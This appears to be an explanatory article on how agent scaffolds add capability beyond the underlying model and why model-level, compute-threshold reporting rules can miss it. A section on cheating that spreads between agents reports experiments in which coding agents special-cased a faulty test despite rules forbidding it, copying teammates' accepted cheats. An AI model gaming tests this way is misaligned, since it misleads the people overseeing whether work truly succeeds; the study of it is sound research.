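# Agent scaffolds and the limits of model-level AI reporting

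## Models, scaffolds and what reporting rules count

An AI agent has two main parts, a model and a scaffold. A developer trains the model at great expense. The scaffold is the software that supplies the model with text, carries out the actions the model outputs and determines when the work is done. Often one company makes the model and another makes the scaffold. Rules for the most advanced AI apply mainly to the model. They require the company that trained it to test it, document it and notify a regulator, often because the training used more than a set amount of computation. Whether these rules give regulators an accurate picture of what AI can do depends on how much of an agent's ability comes from the model rather than the scaffold.

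### The parts of an agent

A model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with connections of varying strength between them. The numbers that record those strengths are called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the network's outputs. In the largest stage, pre-training, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the field by international experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a later stage, post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further using narrower examples and rewards for good outputs. The weights usually stay fixed after release. Running the finished model is called inference, and the computation it takes is called inference compute.

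A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs, so it cannot open a file or visit a website. Making a working product requires adding an interface, tools, data and connecting software, and the result is an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which joins several models to a chat window, web access and content processing. The scaffold is the part of the system that builds the model's inputs, runs its tools, keeps its memory and determines when to stop. Many engineers call it a harness, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a paper on coding agents, treats the two words as synonyms. An agent is a model in a scaffold that takes actions over many steps towards a goal.

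### One request through a coding agent

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows the division of labour. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens after a user types a request, such as one to add a diagram of a program's architecture to its README file. The scaffold assembles a much longer input that contains a list of available tools with descriptions, general instructions, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the name of the current folder, any standing instructions from the user and, finally, the request. OpenAI's server adds its own system message and puts the pieces in order.

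The model's first output is a request for a tool call, in this case a command that prints the README. The model can't run the command itself, so the scaffold runs it on the user's computer, adds the printed text to the end of the earlier input and sends it all back to the model. The next output might be a request to edit the file, which the scaffold handles in the same way. A single task can involve hundreds of these rounds. The loop ends when the model outputs a message to the user with no tool request.

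The model keeps no memory between rounds, so Codex sends it the full history each time. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute once it passes a certain length. By the fiftieth round, the model's only information about the task, apart from what it learned in training, is what the scaffold has kept. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of control theory, where the model has no direct access to the state of the task, only to the part that the scaffold exposes.

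The same loop has a compact formal description. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, defines a harness as three procedures, $h = (C, U, T)$. If $s_t$ is the state of the task at step $t$ (the files, the history, any notes), then each round runs roughly as follows:

$$x_t = C(s_t), \quad y_t \sim \pi_m(x_t), \quad (s_{t+1}, r_t) = U(s_t, y_t)$$

$C$ builds the input $x_t$. The model $m$ samples an output $y_t$ from $\pi_m(x_t)$, a probability distribution over possible responses. $U$ carries out the action, collects the result $r_t$ and updates the state, and $T$ checks whether to stop. The agent is the pair $(m, h)$. Only $\pi_m$ belongs to the model, so a programmer who rewrites $C$, $U$ or $T$ gets a different agent from the same weights.

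### A twenty-person firm

A hypothetical firm of twenty people rents access to a frontier model, one of the most capable available, and sells an agent that finds software vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker break into a program. The firm is a third-party builder, meaning it builds an AI system on a model that someone else trained.

A customer hands over its code. The firm's scaffold divides the code into pieces and sends them to the model one at a time, with instructions about which kinds of flaw to look for and a set of tools: a code search, a debugger and an isolated machine for running the program. If the model outputs a guess that a very long file name will crash the program, the scaffold creates a file with such a name, runs the program on it and returns the crash log. The scaffold might repeat the whole search two hundred times and keep only the findings that crash the program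 every time.

The firm therefore controls the prompts, the tools, the data (perhaps a private collection of past vulnerabilities) and the number of runs, which determines how much inference compute each job uses. It cannot control or inspect the weights, and if the developer replaces the model with a new version, the firm has to accept the change.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that the boundary between model and system was ambiguous in many of them. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters plus the architecture needed to use them, and that everything else belongs to the system. By this definition, the firm's instructions, its collection of past vulnerabilities and its setting for how random the outputs should be are all outside the model. An adapter,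 a small set of extra weights that some kinds of further training attach to an existing model, is part of the model, so adding even a modest one changes the model, whereas no amount of scaffold code does. The distinction can determine who is held responsible for harmful output. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which the court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, over obscene output but did not fault the underlying model, because components the developers had added elicited that output.

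The firm is invented, but its position is common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and only the frontier companies and some Chinese developers used their own models. Only four of the 30 agents had a system card, a published safety document, that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model. The index excludes agents with a single specialised purpose, such as the firm's product, so its figures do not show how well similar companies document their work.

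### Who reports, and on what

Model-level reporting rules require developers to test, document or give notice of models that meet certain criteria. The usual criterion is a training-compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which extra rules apply. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the two schemes that set the pattern, the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked. Both required developers of models above a threshold to notify the government, test for dangerous abilities and guard against theft of the weights. The EU also requires them to assess and reduce the largest risks and to report serious incidents.

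Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI when they wrote, performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations in a week at its rated speed. Reaching the EU threshold of $10^{25}$ operations in a week would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips running at that speed.

That scale is a large part of the case for regulating at the model level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few companies can afford. By overseeing those companies, a regulator can reach the source of nearly every agent on the market. It can also leave small businesses alone, because larger training runs require larger budgets. Heim and Koessler put the chip time for a run of $10^{25}$ operations at about $7 million in 2024, and for $10^{26}$ at about $70 million. The twenty-person firm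 spends nothing close to either amount because it trains no models.

Training compute is also unusually convenient to write into law. A developer can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of data before training starts, so duties can apply before anyone uses the model. Cloud companies that supply the chips can check the total without seeing the developer's secrets. It is also hard to cheat, because although a developer can tune a model to score lower or higher on a particular test, cutting training compute without changing its methods produces a worse model.

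Reporting rules based on compute make sense only if compute is related to ability. The evidence for this relationship comes from scaling laws, which show that a model's prediction error falls as a power of the computation used when developers train larger networks on more data. Lower error tends to bring wider ability, though not smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Small versions could hardly do arithmetic, but performance rose sharply at around $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Such jumps are a reason to examine the largest models closely, since nobody has seen their abilities before.

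The link between compute and danger is looser. Compute predicts error, error predicts ability, and ability predicts risk, but each prediction is imperfect. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a very crude proxy for risk and want thresholds to act only as a first filter. A model that exceeds the threshold would get a closer look, and tests of what it can do would then determine which safeguards it needs. Some dangerous models will fall below any such threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions MegaSyn, a drug-design tool that produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours when its users set it to look for toxic molecules.

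The number of models above a fixed threshold will not stay small either. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed $10^{25}$ operations by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. A threshold that moves with the largest training run so far would catch a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. Under either threshold, there would be far fewer models than products that companies build on them, which is probably the best practical argument for using the model as the unit of reporting.

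### The assumption underneath

Model-level reporting assumes that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the computation and data used to train it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) identify this assumption in *Position*, where they use the term model-level governance for measures based on a model's capability profile. If the assumption holds, a developer can test a model once, before release, and the results will be a fair guide to every product built on it.

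The methods of counting training compute reflect the same idea. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators count only pre-training. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training and that further training usually adds only about one per cent to the total. Builders also retrain the same model repeatedly for their own purposes, so a new count each time would burden many companies for little gain. The EU's method also includes later training before the model's release. Neither method counts the firm's scaffold, because it involves no training, even if it improves the agent's ability to find vulnerabilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* acknowledges that better prompting and heavier use of inference compute can both improve performance, and that the usual definition of training compute leaves out both.

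Heim and Koessler answer that the threshold only selects models for testing, and that the tests should include scaffolds and other enhancements to bring out as much of a model's ability as possible, which is called elicitation. This is reasonable, but it makes the whole arrangement depend on how well the developer's tests cover what other people will later build.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how, since January 2025, gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. Developers still do the post-training, so rules that apply to developers can cover it. But anyone who pays for extra computation at the time of use can have it, including a twenty-person firm.

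### Three ways to fail

Goemans and colleagues describe three ways model-level governance can get worse. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which trains frontier models and might welcome duties on other companies. However, the paper argues for adding to the developer's duties, not replacing them.

They call one of these elicitation failure, meaning that it becomes harder for developers to discover what their models can do when other people use them. The developer in the example might test its model on vulnerability-finding with a simple scaffold and twenty runs per program, and report a modest ability. The firm, with a debugger, its private data and two hundred runs, might then find flaws that the developer's tests missed. The developer's report could be accurate and still mislead a regulator about what customers can buy.

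In a mitigation failure, by contrast, the developer finds the dangerous ability but cannot make it safe. Vulnerability-finding is hard to mitigate because training the model to refuse all such work would leave the firm without a product and its customers' flaws unfixed, but if the model still helps, an attacker with a similar scaffold may get the same help.

The remaining danger is overhang cost, the expected harm from an ability that the tests missed. It can grow even if testing gets no worse, because the stakes can rise. A developer's failure to notice that its model can break programs is harmless if they are toy programs, but could be disastrous if they run a hospital.

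Goemans and colleagues concentrate on elicitation failure, as do the sections that follow. Their reason is largely cost. Few companies can afford to train a model at or near the frontier, whereas building a scaffold takes only expertise and some inference compute, and anyone can copy it once its design is public. They accept that the model still limits what a scaffold can achieve, since the best-known feats of scaffolded agents relied on models at or near the frontier.

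## How a scaffold adds capability without changing the model

Zhang and colleagues describe a model on its own as open-loop, meaning that it produces an output but gets no information about the effect, like a heater with no thermostat. The scaffold closes the loop by feeding the result of each action back to the model.

Zhang and colleagues name three properties that depend on this loop. An agent is stable if its expected distance from the goal does not grow from one step to the next, or $\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t] \le V(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state of the task at step $t$ and $V$ measures the distance. Context drift is the rate at which information that matters to the task drops out of the model's input. Control lag is the number of steps between when an error is detected and when a correction reaches the model. They attribute all three properties to the scaffold alone. This goes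 too far, because a more capable model is better at noticing errors in the text it receives, though no model can notice an error that is missing from that text.

To see how the parts of a scaffold work, one study tested three models on 100 real bug-fixing tasks with minimal, improved and full scaffolds, then examined the logs of successful and failed runs.

### Tools

A tool gives the model facts it would otherwise have to guess. As with Codex, the model requests a tool in a fixed text format and the scaffold returns the result, such as a crash log from the twenty-person firm's product. Goemans and colleagues give a real example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers.

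Tool use fails when the model makes a malformed request, picks the wrong tool or misreads the result. The minimal scaffold gave the model long descriptions of every tool and passed on raw error messages. The improved scaffold offered only the tools relevant to the task, with short descriptions and consistently formatted errors. Its logs contained fewer malformed outputs and less repeated exploration. Some runs still went wrong because the model treated a failed command as evidence. For instance, a test command that selects no tests reports no failures, just as a passing run does.

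### Retrieval and memory

In retrieval, the scaffold scores each document in a store against a query and copies the best matches into the model's input. When the firm's agent examines code that reads file names, its scaffold can fetch reports of past flaws in similar code. Zhang and colleagues' improved scaffold applied the same method to the agent's own history, returning the five earlier steps that best matched the current one by keyword. The matching can miss useful documents. For example, a report that describes a "buffer overrun" may score poorly against a query about long file names, and nothing in the input then shows that the report is missing.

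Some scaffolds let the model choose which documents to open. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a library of skills, which are written procedures for particular jobs. Agents running GPT-5 opened almost none of them. When the library held only skills relevant to the task, Codex with the newer GPT-5.5 used 82% of them and Anthropic's Claude Code used 15%. How much a library helps can therefore depend on the model using it.

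The scaffold must also manage the agent's growing history. Zhang and colleagues' minimal scaffold kept every step, up to about 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Their improved scaffold summarised older steps and kept the input under 32,000 tokens. With GPT-5.4, this cut total token use across the experiment from 18.9 million to 9.7 million. It also helped the agents finish. Under the minimal scaffold, they often reached a plausible fix but then lost the relevant facts in a long history or used up their 50 steps.

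Summaries can lose facts too. If the firm's scaffold drops the note that a suspected flaw turned out to be harmless, the agent may investigate the flaw again. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring such losses as $\delta_t = D_{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_0)$, the statistical divergence between the content of the input at step $t$ and at the start. This measure is rough because the input should also change when an agent makes progress. They also suggest a more direct measure, the share of relevant files, tests and constraints still present in the input at each step.

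A scaffold can also carry memory across tasks by saving notes from one task and supplying them in the next. In Ke and colleagues' experiments, the best such method raised the success rate on office workflow tasks from 30.2% to 38.6%. It did not help on a second, harder set of tasks, where the model scored 10.1% with it and 12.2% without it.

### Checking and retrying

A scaffold can check an output by running a test, confirming that the format is right or having a model review it. If the check fails, the scaffold sends the error back for another attempt or restores an earlier saved state. Zhang and colleagues' full scaffold did all of this and also watched for repeated actions. With the improved scaffold, agents sometimes submitted a patch that fixed the target bug but broke something else. The full scaffold's checks often caught such patches before submission.

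Small improvements per step matter because long tasks multiply errors. Suppose a task has twenty steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds 95% of the time. The whole task succeeds with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Now suppose the scaffold detects 80% of failures and retries each once, with the same 95% chance of success. A step then succeeds with probability

$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.988,$$

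and the task with probability $0.988^{20}$, or about 79%. The model is no better at any single attempt, and the scaffold repeats only 4% of steps.

This calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, that a retry is as likely to work as a first attempt and that the check never rejects a good step. More generally, if $p$ is the chance that a first attempt succeeds, $d$ the share of failures detected, $r$ the chance that a retry succeeds and $f$ the share of good steps wrongly rejected, a step succeeds with probability $p + (1-p)dr - pf(1-r)$. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

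| Case | One step | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 95% | 36% |
| Detects 80% of failures, retries once | 98.8% | 79% |
| Same, but retries work only half the time | 97% | 54% |
| Same, but detects only half of failures | 97.4% | 59% |
| Same, but rejects 10% of good steps | 98.3% | 71% |

Retries often do worse than first attempts because whatever caused the failure is still there. If the model lacks the knowledge for a step, asking again rarely helps. False alarms also cost money because they make the scaffold repeat more steps, 13.5% instead of 4% in the last case.

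The gain from checking also depends on whether steps fail independently. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and never fail, while steps in the other half succeed 90% of the time. The average step still succeeds 95% of the time, but 56% of tasks now succeed without checking and 78% with it. The gain shrinks from 43 percentage points to 22 because the failures are concentrated in fewer tasks. Late detection is also a problem, because if a check reports an error three steps after it happened, the scaffold has to undo three steps or let the agent build on a mistake.

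This approach depends on a good check, and the firm is lucky to have one because a crash is easy to detect and is convincing proof of a flaw. But a flaw that lets one customer read another's records causes no crash, so this check would miss it. Companies using frontier models for cyber defence told Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, that without specialist tools and strong validation, the models can produce many findings that are technically possible but hard to confirm or act on.

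### Choosing among many attempts

A scaffold can also send the same problem to the model many times and select from the results. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-q)^k$. If a single run finds a flaw 2% of the time, twenty runs have a 33% chance of finding it and two hundred have a 98% chance.

To benefit from this, the scaffold has to identify the successful attempt. With a reliable test, such as a crash, it can keep any attempt that passes. If no such test exists, it can take a vote, which works if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed results from 14 pairings of models and benchmarks. Single runs averaged 67.0% accuracy, and a majority vote over five runs averaged 74.7%. Voting would work poorly for the firm in the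 example above, because 98 of every 100 runs miss the flaw and would outvote the two that find it.

Extra attempts also don't help if the model has no chance of success. For example, a flaw that depends on an undocumented file format might have $q = 0$ until the scaffold supplies the documentation.

### Three kinds of gain

Goemans and colleagues divide improvements that do not come from a better base model into three kinds. Inference gain comes from spending more computation when the model runs, through longer reasoning or more attempts. Systems gain comes from tools, prompts, scaffolds and teams of agents. They also count narrow further training as systems gain, although it changes the model's weights rather than the scaffold. Asset gain comes from resources that the developer and its testers lack, such as classified data, special hardware or a collection of undisclosed vulnerabilities.

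The firm uses all three. The table below uses invented numbers for one hard flaw and again assumes that runs are independent.

| What the agent has | Chance per run | 20 runs | 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a simple scaffold | 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| Plus code search and debugger | 1% | 18% | 87% |
| Plus private collection of past flaws | 2% | 33% | 98% |

An elicitation failure can therefore be large. Twenty runs of the simple scaffold would almost certainly miss a flaw that the firm's product nearly always finds. The difference comes from both the tools and the number of runs. Better tools and data make each run more likely to find the flaw, and extra runs turn a small chance into near certainty.

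Most products add much less than this. Goemans and colleagues say that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully extend what AI can do, because basic tools and prompting methods are now everywhere. They expect complex scaffolds to gain more as models improve, while simple ones gain less. The benefit of extra computation at inference also depends on the model. It was small for earlier models and grew after developers began training models to reason at length. Someone other than the developer can add these gains after training, but training largely determines how big they can be.

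Of the three, asset gain is the hardest for a developer to anticipate, because although the developer can buy more computation or build a better scaffold for its tests, it cannot test with data it does not have. But fewer outsiders can exploit these gains, because the assets are restricted.

### Teams of agents

In a multi-agent system, the scaffold runs several agents, often on the same model, each with its own input and history. A coordinating agent may divide the task, assign the parts and combine the answers. Or the agents may exchange messages directly or work alone until the end. Multi-agent systems already search for vulnerabilities on a large scale. The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, describes Microsoft's MDASH as a scaffold in which more than 100 specialised agents find, debate and prove flaws (ASD, 2026).

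Separate histories let agents explore in parallel without filling one another's context windows, but each agent receives only a compressed account of what the others have done. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested when the benefit outweighs this drawback. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team across six sets of tasks and models from three companies, in 260 configurations. They kept prompts and tools the same throughout and gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of reasoning rounds in total.

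The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1% against 34.9% for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. One member of the team could study regulatory filings while others worked on different sources. In PlanCraft, which involves making objects in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object. The teams split those few steps into separate jobs, and some agents spent their rounds looking up information that every agent could already see. On real software bugs, teams did 2% to 15% worse, although each configuration was tested on only 20 tasks.

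Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of tasks. Their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in scores, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of configurations not used to fit it. They report that teams without a coordinator amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with one. These figures estimate the extra work caused by failed coordination. Teams' actual failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents.

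Many apparent gains from using a team of agents come from extra computation at inference, since five agents use several times as much as one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine studies found 123 comparisons in which a team beat one run of a single agent. In 53 of them, the advantage vanished or reversed when the single agent could make several attempts. Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found a similar result when teams and single agents had equal reasoning budgets. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times the computation only tied with one agent.

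Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If every agent starts with the same information, discussion can't add information about the answer, although it can help the agents use what they have. Teams help more when their members hold different evidence. The firm might therefore benefit from assigning agents to separate parts of a program too large for one context window, but if the program is small, it would probably do better to spend the money on repeated runs.

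### When a larger scaffold loses ground

Builders usually add to a scaffold over time, and the additions can break things that used to work. *EvoHarnessBench* tests this with 802 tasks, 520 tools, 42 skills and 62 specialist agents. Ke and colleagues released the tools, skills or agents in three to six stages, starting with the ones needed for the most tasks. At each stage they retested the agent on earlier tasks. The weights stayed fixed and everything needed for the earlier tasks was still available, so any consistent loss came from the larger scaffold.

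The paper measures the loss by comparing success on each group of tasks when first introduced, $P_{i,i}$, with success on the same group at the final stage, $P_{T,i}$, and averaging the differences over all groups except the last. In the worst cases, performance on old tasks fell by 5.3% as tools accumulated, 4.0% with skills and 34.7% with agents, all relative to the earlier level. The paper's opening summary gives larger drops of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%. The agent figures need particular caution because the system solved only about 4% of tasks in the worst-affected set, so losing a third of its successes means very few tasks.

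Judging from the logs, when an agent failed a task it had once solved, the usual cause was that the coordinator had stopped calling on a specialist it needed. Distraction by irrelevant new specialists was a less important cause.

On office workflow tasks, agents with the full tool catalogue succeeded 30.2% of the time, against 26.0% for agents given only the tools each task required, but the full catalogue nearly tripled token use. A larger scaffold can raise the average success rate while removing particular abilities, so a test of last month's version may overstate or understate what the current version can do.

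### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share work can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade special treatment of the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

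When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose scaffold kept a shared record of submissions and whether each was accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

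Part of the effect came from the word "accepted". Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But in one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Whatever the label, these agents could see a method that passed the test. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before acceptance. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted.

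Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, every agent in the networks followed the rule.

These rates probably overstate what would happen in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every problem had a test that no honest solution could pass. The rates also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But a developer that tested a susceptible model's agents one at a time would have measured a cheating rate of 7% and had no sign of the 94% rate. Vaid recommends that tests of frontier models let agents see one another's graded work, and that scaffolds mark work as accepted only after it passes tests hidden from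 the agents.

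## Measuring scaffold gains as extra training compute

A regulator that sets a threshold in training operations would want to measure a scaffold's benefit in the same unit. Test scores don't provide this directly, because a ten-point gain on a mathematics test and a ten-point gain on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would be needed to match the improvement from a given enhancement. They applied it to methods that improve a model at low cost after its main training, including scaffolds, prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training on narrow data.

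### How the measure works

The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score $p$ of a model trained with compute $C$, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score $p^*$ of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute $C'$ that a model without the enhancement would need to score $p^*$.
4. Divide to get the gain, $C'/C$.

Ideally the developer trained every model in the comparison compute-optimally, meaning that no smaller amount of compute could have produced the same score.

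The third step is the hard one because it can require a model that nobody has trained. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other people's published results, which usually covered only a few model sizes. They looked for cases where a small model with the enhancement beat a larger one without it. $C'$ must then exceed the larger model's compute, so the ratio of the larger model's compute to the smaller model's is a lower bound on the gain.

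Toolformer, for example, is a language model of 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations to train, compared with about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ for GPT-3, but it beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. The gain on those tests is therefore equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute, though this figure is less reliable because the two models also differed in design and training data.

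### Figures from 2023

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5. These are some of the results:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost (share of training compute) | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Above 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought (a prompt to reason step by step) | Above 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
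| Verification (a trained checker picks the best of 100 answers) | Above 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| LATS agent | Above 10 on HumanEval, a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Tree of thoughts | Too little data | None | About 100 times |

These figures are now history. They come from GPT-3, GPT-4 and other models of that period, all far weaker than today's.

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) is the closest of these to a modern agent. It has the model write several candidate programs, test them, comment on what went wrong and continue from the most promising one. This takes up to 80 model calls, with two calls for each of five candidates at up to eight levels. GPT-3.5 in this scaffold beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5.

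That bound is less certain than it appears. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos, lists four published HumanEval scores for GPT-4 without a scaffold, ranging from 67% to 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, so it would not have beaten the highest of the four. The paper also reports that LATS's creators put its running cost at about 168 times that of a single answer, roughly double the earlier estimate.

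Tree of thoughts, which has a model propose and rate partial solutions, did well on all three tasks its creators tried, but their results did not allow an estimate of the equivalent training compute. For many agent scaffolds, no estimate is possible because a model can't do the task at all without a scaffold. No amount of training would let the twenty-person firm's model use a debugger without one, so $C'$ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agents instead, which would measure how much better one scaffold is than another but not the total gain from scaffolding.

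### A scaffold against a threshold

Suppose that scores on a test of vulnerability-finding rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and that the firm's scaffold adds 7 points. The gain is then

$$\frac{C'}{C} = 10^{7/10} \approx 5.$$

If the developer trained the model with $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, the firm's agent performs on this test like a model trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$. The model itself stays under a threshold of $10^{25}$, so the extra duties do not apply. A scaffold that added just over 4 points would have been enough to raise the agent's equivalent training compute above the threshold.

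The answer depends on the test as much as on the scaffold. If scores rose by 20 points per tenfold increase in training compute, the same 7 points would be a gain of only 2.2, equivalent to about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations and still below the threshold. If they rose by 5 points, the gain would be 25, equivalent to $10^{26}$ operations. A very high gain may therefore mean only that extra training barely raises scores on that test. Davidson and colleagues encountered this problem with Minerva, a model that Google trained further on scientific text. Combining that training with a majority vote gave an estimated gain of 6 on an easier mathematics test and 1.2 million on a harder one. They regard some of these estimates as implausibly high.

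In this example, the models with the most training compute could still be the most capable ones, because the same scaffold would probably help a model above the threshold too. But with the scaffold, a model needs less training compute to reach a given ability. If scaffolds always gave a gain of 5, a regulator could correct for them by lowering the threshold from $10^{25}$ to $2 \times 10^{24}$, though the lower threshold would cover many more models. Because the gain isn't constant, no single correction would work.

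### Differences between tasks and models

Toolformer's gain was above 20 on some tests, but it had no gain on translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system. For LATS, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 400 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, but they had only two data points for estimating the effect of training compute. Extra training usually improves a model across many tasks, while a scaffold may help with only some. The model in the example is therefore like one trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations at finding vulnerabilities, but perhaps not at other tasks. Published gains may also be higher than typical ones, because researchers tend to choose tests on which their method does well.

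Gains also vary with model size. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools, and chain-of-thought prompting usually helped larger models more. This variation means that two ways of measuring the gain in compute can give different answers. Suppose a scaffold adds 3 points to a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations and 7 points to one trained with $10^{25}$, and plain models' scores again rise 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. A plain model would need 5 times as much compute as the larger model to match that model with its scaffold. The gain can also be measured by how much training compute the scaffold saves. If the scaffold's benefit grows steadily between those two training levels, a model with the scaffold could match the larger plain model using about 3.2 times less compute. Both are reasonable measures of the gain, and they agree only if the gain is the same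 at every scale.

Davidson and colleagues' second estimate for chain of thought shows how much the figures depend on the models tested. Their first estimate used Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. This made extra compute look less useful than it was and inflated the gain. With newer models, the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one and the formula gave a meaningless gain of 0.05, even though the prompt raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

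### Forecasting the total

The combined gain from all enhancements over the following years is what matters for a model already on the market. Lifland and colleagues tried to forecast this gain for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, using results published up to October 2023. They scaled the published gains down to fit an imagined average task, for example turning a gain of 20 on question answering into 8. Then they estimated how much each new method added to earlier ones of the same kind.

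By October 2023, this gave gains of 169 for better training data, 161 for choosing among answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplying these together would give about 860 million, which nobody believes, because the methods overlap. Lifland and colleagues instead sorted the five gains from largest to smallest, $G_0$ to $G_4$, and gave each one less weight than the one before:

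$$\text{total gain} = \prod_{i=0}^{4} G_i^{\,M^i}, \qquad M = 0.6.$$

With these inputs, the formula gives a total of about 45,000. But $M$ is a guess, and they consider any value from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible. The total is about 1,200 at 0.3 and about 2.4 million at 0.8. Their forecast of the total's yearly growth is less sensitive but still ranges from 4 times to 40 times, with a central estimate of 10 times.

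Lifland and colleagues rightly ask readers not to take the number too seriously. Part of the trend comes from newer methods, which tend to use more computation to produce each answer. The growth must also slow for any one model. They point out that it would be practically impossible for such methods to bring GPT-2, a 2019 model, up to GPT-4's level at competitive programming. For future work, they recommend running experiments on how enhancements combine and mostly tracking raw performance instead of converting it into compute. Davidson and colleagues also expected diminishing returns, but they thought later enhancements would still add significantly to what models can do, so they proposed a safety buffer in developers' tests.

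### When training includes the scaffold

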